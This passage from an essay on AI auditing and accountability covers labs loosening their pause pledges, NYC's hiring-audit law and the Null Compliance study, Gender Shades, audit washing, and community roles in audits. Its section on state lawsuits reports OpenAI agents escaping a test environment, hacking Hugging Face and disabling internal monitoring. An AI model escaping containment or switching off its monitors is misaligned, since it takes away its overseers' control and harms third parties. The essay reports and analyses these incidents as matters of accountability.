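A company can also respond to an awkward finding by changing the rule it broke. In its Summer 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their systems approached dangerous limits. Some of the companies now make a pause depend on what competitors do. The institute's reviewers called this a "moving goalpost" and urged Anthropic to reverse the change in the third version of its safety policy.

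An audit against the new policy could be entirely favourable, as with the pharmacy chain's definition of "promptly". The auditor would notice that the company had loosened its limit only if she compared successive versions of the policy with the dates when the company's models approached the old limit.

The companies could reply that a promise to stop does little good if a less careful rival carries on. But they could have made that argument when they made the promises, so an auditor would ask what had changed since. A company has a better case for changing its limit if it learned that the limit was based on the wrong measure than if it found the limit inconvenient. The auditor would also ask who proposed the change, whether the safety staff supported it, and whether the board knew which model was closest to the limit at the time.

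The index can't show whether anyone inside the companies objected. In many cases, there may have been no auditor to object. In December 2025, Gomez and colleagues saw little evidence that anyone was providing assurance on leading developers' compliance with their own safety frameworks or on their governance as a whole. Most outside work addressed narrower questions, such as what a particular model could do.

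### How a company could measure the effect

A large company could test its own audit department more rigorously than either accounting study could. Suppose it runs 40 customer-service chatbots, each with its own team. It could audit 20 chosen at random this spring, leave the other 20 until autumn, and compare the two groups in late summer. Random selection should spread the better-run teams across both groups, so a difference between the groups would be less likely to reflect existing good management.

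The company should judge the audits' effect from records instead of managers' ratings. Someone who doesn't know which teams the auditors visited could sample harm reports from each chatbot, check how many received a correct answer on time, and ask the people who complained whether the company had put things right. If the audited teams answered 80 per cent of reports correctly and on time, and the other teams 65 per cent, the audits probably helped.

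Audited teams may tell teams still awaiting an audit what the auditors look for, which would make the difference between the two groups look smaller. A team may also improve for a month and then slip back, so the company should measure again a year later. The random order must not delay an audit where someone is in danger. If people are reporting that a chatbot gives harmful medical advice, the auditors should audit it first and leave it out of the comparison.

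## Whether internal audits make an organisation answerable to the people harmed

Suppose the pharmacy chain's executives act on everything their internal auditors recommend. They hire staff to cover August, pharmacists start reading every harm report within two working days, and the chatbot stops telling people on blood thinners that they can take ibuprofen. The chain is now safer for future customers, but the woman who went to hospital still doesn't know why nobody read her daughter's email in time, and nobody has considered whether the chain owes her anything.

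In Bovens's terms, the chain has accounted for itself to its board but not to her. To account to her, it would have to tell her what the auditors found, and an outside body such as a court, regulator or ombudsman would have to be able to judge and penalise it. She would also need standing, which here means a recognised right to bring the case, see the evidence and challenge the outcome. Without it, she might learn from a newspaper that a regulator had fined the chain and still get no apology or money.

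The internal auditors have already traced the email and found the gap in the rota. The chain could send her that part of their report, but it may have no duty to. New York City has tried a law that requires companies to disclose audit results but does little else.

### What New York employers must publish

Local Law 144 covers software that scores or ranks people who apply for jobs or promotion. Since July 2023, employers who use such a tool have had to hire an independent auditor every year, post a summary of the results on their website and tell candidates about the tool, as DLA Piper explains. For each sex and ethnic group, the auditor calculates an "impact ratio", the group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. If the software selects 50 of 100 men and 36 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.72. That is below the 0.8 threshold of the four-fifths rule, but Local Law 144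 sets no minimum and doesn't require the employer to do anything about a low ratio. State auditors later called the law's enforcement ineffective.

For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 Cornell University students looked for employers' audits and notices to applicants in October and November 2023, as a job seeker might. They searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers for up to 30 minutes each. The researchers then checked the students' findings and asked employers to point out anything missing. Eighteen employers had posted an audit, 13 had posted a notice, and 11 had posted both.

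The study can't show that about 95 per cent of the employers were breaking the law, because the law applies only if the software's score is the sole factor in a decision, counts for more than any other factor, or overrules other conclusions, including a person's. Employers judge for themselves whether they meet these conditions. Two companies could use identical software, and only one would have to publish an audit. Some employers may have used no such software, been waiting for an auditor, or sent their notices by email. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

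Of the 391 employers, 267 had jobs open in New York, and 14 of these had posted an audit. The share of covered employers that met the duty to publish could have been 100% if only those 14 used software that the law covers, or about 10% if half of the 267 did. An outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer has broken the law, a problem that Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". Their sample came mostly from employers that hire Cornell graduates, but published audits were rare elsewhere too. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) reports only nineteen in the law's first six months.

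The published audits were also suspiciously favourable. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues examined were below 0.8. In interviews for a companion study, people in the audit industry said that many, perhaps most, tools on the market fall below that level. Several audit firms said clients had paid for an audit and then decided not to post it. One employer had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 for two groups, though possibly because it had stopped using the software.

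An employer with a poor audit result has a financial reason to hide it. The city can fine an employer up to $1,500 a day for a violation, or $547,500 over a year. A discrimination lawsuit could cost much more, and the audit contains the figures the plaintiff would need.

Even an applicant who finds an audit can do little with it. She may learn that the ratio for women was 0.72, but not whether the software misjudged her, and the employer doesn't have to reconsider her application. Local Law 144 gives her no right to sue. If she belongs to a small ethnic group, the audit may not include a ratio for it, because employers can leave out groups that make up less than 2 per cent of the data. They omitted a fifth of the ratios for this reason, mostly those of indigenous groups.

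Wright and colleagues suggest defining the covered software by its purpose, regardless of how much weight an employer says it gives the score, and adding a central register of audits and a minimum ratio. With that definition and the register, a regulator could treat a missing audit as evidence of a breach. The applicant would still need someone to review her own case.

One employer told the researchers that it had stopped using such software for its New York jobs, so the law can change what employers do even if few applicants read an audit. Nobody knows whether the recruiters who replaced the software treat applicants more fairly.

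### When outsiders name the companies

Outside researchers can publish results that a company would prefer to keep private. In 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published *Gender Shades*, an audit of commercial software that classifies the gender of a face in a photograph. They used portraits of members of parliament to test products from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii, which makes Face++. All three products made the most mistakes with darker-skinned women.

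In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the first audit's test in August 2018 and added Amazon and Kairos. The table gives the error rates for darker-skinned women.

| Company | Named in the first audit | 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Megvii (Face++) | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |
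| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |

The three named companies released new versions within seven months, and Raji and Buolamwini found that their error rates for darker-skinned women fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. The companies improved most for this group, on which the first audit had criticised them. Amazon and Kairos, which the audit had not named, still had error rates similar to those of 2017. These results suggest that naming the companies pushed them to act.

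The comparison doesn't prove that publicity caused the improvement, mainly because nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017. If Amazon's error rate was 55 per cent then, Amazon improved more than Microsoft did, without anyone naming it. The researchers also didn't choose the named companies at random, and those companies may already have been planning new versions. Their engineers knew which kind of portrait the researchers had used, so the software may have improved less on ordinary snapshots. The comparison could also understate the effect of publicity, since Amazon and Kairos could read about the first audit and start improving. A stronger study would test ten companies, publish the results of five chosen at random, and test all ten again a year later.

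Outside audits can also change what other examiners look for. According to Raji and colleagues, a US government institute that regularly tests face recognition had not measured differences between demographic groups before *Gender Shades*. In 2019, the institute reported that the software was up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people than white men.

A company can often dispute a test by someone who can't see how customers use the product. Vecchione and colleagues describe how the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) tried Amazon's face recognition on members of Congress, and the software wrongly matched 28 of them to mugshots. Amazon objected that the ACLU should have set the software to report only matches with 99 per cent confidence, as the company recommended for public safety. The ACLU had used the default setting of 80 per cent. Finding out which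 setting police officers used would have required their records, which an internal auditor is more likely to get than an outsider.

Publicity seems to have given these companies a reason to improve their products, but a woman whom an earlier version had misclassified got nothing from it and probably never knew about the error.

### The charge of audit washing

Critics use the term "audit washing" for audits that earn a company trust without examining what matters, even if the report contains nothing false. Clearview AI said its face recognition was "100% accurate across all demographic groups" by the ACLU's method. Raji and colleagues point out that this claim did not address the legal cases about how Clearview had obtained people's photographs.

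Companies can use audits in this way partly because calling a system "audited" commits them to so little. *Who Audits the Auditors?*, by Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, describes AI audits as popular but poorly defined. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026), a study of audits of software that interprets DNA evidence, explains how a fixed standard can make the problem worse instead of better. An audit can comply with the standard's wording without achieving what its creators wanted, and still gain credibility from the standard.

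New York's Local Law 144 requires figures on sex and ethnicity but not on age or disability, so an auditor could follow its rules perfectly and miss discrimination against older applicants. Wright and colleagues mention the first case of algorithmic hiring bias that the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission settled, in 2023, which concerned software that automatically rejected older applicants. The rules also leave auditors to decide how to get access to the software and what evidence to collect, according to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024).

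The strongest objection is that a weak audit can be worse than none. Suppose a regulator inspects one in five companies but skips those that have passed an audit. An inspection would lead to €1 million in fines for a careless company and none for a careful one. By paying €50,000 for an undemanding audit, the careless company avoids an average of €200,000 in fines, while the careful company has no such reason to buy one. The regulator then skips the companies it most needs to inspect. Customers and journalists may also stop asking questions, and anyone who complains has to challenge the audit certificate as well as the company.

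This argument depends on people believing the audit. Clearview's claim shows that a company has tried to borrow credibility, but it doesn't show how many regulators or customers became less wary as a result.

Defenders of internal audit reply that even a flattering audit leaves records that others can demand. If the pharmacy chain's auditors compared forty emails with the log, a court can order the chain to hand over the auditors' working papers, whatever the chain published in its summary. Without an audit, the emails might no longer exist.

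Caputo (2026) similarly argues in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* that when government agencies use AI, outsiders can't review a decision or impose penalties for it if they can't understand it or identify who was responsible. He wants agencies to keep a file on each AI system's purpose, tests, monitoring and versions. He also wants courts to defer to agencies that have audited their AI against set standards. That deference would make weak audits more dangerous, because they could protect a decision in court as well as in the press.

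In their reply, the defenders assume that people will keep writing things down when they know a court may read them. An engineer who expects a lawsuit may phone her manager instead of sending a message, and the company's lawyers may advise against studying a problem at all. The unposted New York audits fit this explanation, though Wright and colleagues say their data can't prove it. Their interviews suggest that some employers were willing to pay for the information if they could keep it private.

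A law can reduce this problem by making the basic records compulsory, so that a missing log is itself a breach. It could also protect an auditor's candid opinions while keeping dates, test results and harm reports available to the courts. Some lawmakers might go further and reduce the fines for companies that publish a bad result and fix the fault by a deadline. That could encourage candour, but the people harmed should still be able to claim compensation, even if the company has disclosed and fixed the fault.

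### State lawsuits against OpenAI

In 2026, several American states asked courts to judge what OpenAI had said about safety. Florida sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June, alleging that they concealed serious risks and suppressed internal safety warnings (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, 2026). The state wants damages, a court order and penalties of up to $10,000 per violation (PPC Land, *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*, 2026).

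At least eight states sued OpenAI in October under their consumer protection laws, according to *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (Associated Press, 2026). They allege that ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice and coached people to harm themselves or others, and that OpenAI misled the public into thinking it had tested the chatbot adequately. OpenAI responded that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them. The lawsuits may be based entirely on events before August 2026, when OpenAI introduced a version for teenagers, although the states doubt that the current version is any safer.

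California sued OpenAI on 16 November over the July attack in which the company's AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The California Attorney General's Office alleges in its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that OpenAI assured the public that it tested its models under strict control while failing to follow its own internal policies. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that California wants a judge to order changes and make the company give up any profits from the practices the state calls risky.

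OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a challenge every major AI lab had identified. He said that since the attack, OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from their instructions.

California relies partly on such publications. According to Boone, the attorney general cites an October report from OpenAI that agents inside the company had been able to disable monitoring, and a later paper that found more capable models are harder to supervise. Another company's lawyers might conclude that publishing less is safer. But the state also complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. If a court penalised the secrecy more heavily than the published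 admissions, companies would have a reason to be open.

Internal audit records could help either side. If auditors had warned before July that agents could escape the test environment, the state could use the warning to show that executives knew of the risk. If competent auditors had tested the environment and found it secure, OpenAI could cite their work in its defence.

These lawsuits could provide the outside judge and the sanction that an internal audit lacks. In August 2026, Meta settled claims by nearly every state for $18 billion and agreed to add child-safety measures to Facebook and Instagram, the Associated Press reports. But a court usually hears such a case long after the harm, and the attorney general decides which claims to bring and when to settle. A parent whose child followed ChatGPT's advice may have to sue separately to get an answer about that child.

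Consumer protection law is also less useful against a developer that says nothing about its testing. California's complaint doesn't depend entirely on OpenAI's statements, because the state also argues that the company's conduct endangers the public and is therefore a "public nuisance".

### Giving affected people a formal part

Rakova and Dobbe (2023), in *Algorithms as Social-Ecological-Technological Systems*, cite a survey of 189 people who lead algorithmic audits or do closely related work. Their biggest difficulties were getting organisations to agree to an audit and having no way to enforce their recommendations. Rakova and Dobbe want audits to draw on more kinds of evidence, publish more of their results and give people a meaningful route to redress.

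One way to make an organisation more answerable is to give affected people seats when auditors decide what to examine. New York City's Resident Audit Committee is a working example. At the benefits department, the blind woman's disability group could insist that the auditors examine letters as well as the chatbot. A seat does little to make the department answerable if it can ignore the group's vote or if the group never sees the final report.

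Communities could also have a right to trigger an audit. Raji and colleagues found that public inspectors in other fields often start from a complaint or a sign of high risk, because they can't inspect everyone. For AI, a law might require an independent audit once 25 people have reported similar harm within six months. But the four members of the disability group would never reach that number, so the law would also need another way to trigger audits for small groups and grave harms.

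A national incident system where anyone could report harm from AI would help connect cases. For example, two benefits claimants in different cities could discover that the same company's chatbot had given them both the wrong deadline. Such a system would still miss people who don't know that AI was involved, so a regulator should also inspect some organisations at random.

Outside auditors also need access and legal protection. Hartmann and colleagues criticise the EU AI Act for giving researchers and civil society no right to data or models. They also want journalists and campaign groups to have access under the Digital Services Act. Raji and colleagues list protection against retaliation among the features of a sound audit system. With access and protection, the disability group could hire its own expert to test the chatbot. A regulator could require the expert to keep personal data secure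 and to report dangerous faults privately first.

Community participation in audits has been tried longest in civil rights work. The groups behind the community self-surveys of the 1940s and 1950s had no civil rights statutes to invoke, so they had to rely on "persuasion and cooperation", as Vecchione and colleagues write. Some met the organisations they had studied to discuss the results. By the 1970s there were laws to enforce, and the US Department of Housing and Urban Development paid for large audits in which community groups and researchers sent people to look for homes in person. These audits showed discrimination against Black tenants and buyers across the country and influenced federal policy.

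This history suggests that community evidence has more effect when it has legal backing, although much else changed in America between the 1940s and the 1970s. It also shows that participation can easily fade. The partnerships were expensive, and universities gave researchers little credit for them. A company or regulator that wants lasting participation would therefore have to pay for it every year, not only after a scandal.

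The organisation also has to decide who speaks for the community. Suppose the benefits department gives its one seat to the city's largest disability group. Most of the group's members use wheelchairs, and they may care more about ramps than about letters that a screen reader can't read. The department might also prefer a group that depends on it for grants. It could instead reserve seats for several groups, choose some members by lot from people who use the service, and publish the views of those who disagree with the majority. No arrangement will represent everyone, but people can at least see who took part and who paid them.

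A representative's authority should also have limits. The disability group might agree to end its complaint if the department promises to make all future letters readable. This could help thousands of claimants, but the blind woman would still be without the $900 a month she lost. The group can negotiate over the letters on everyone's behalf, but only she should be able to give up her claim to the money.
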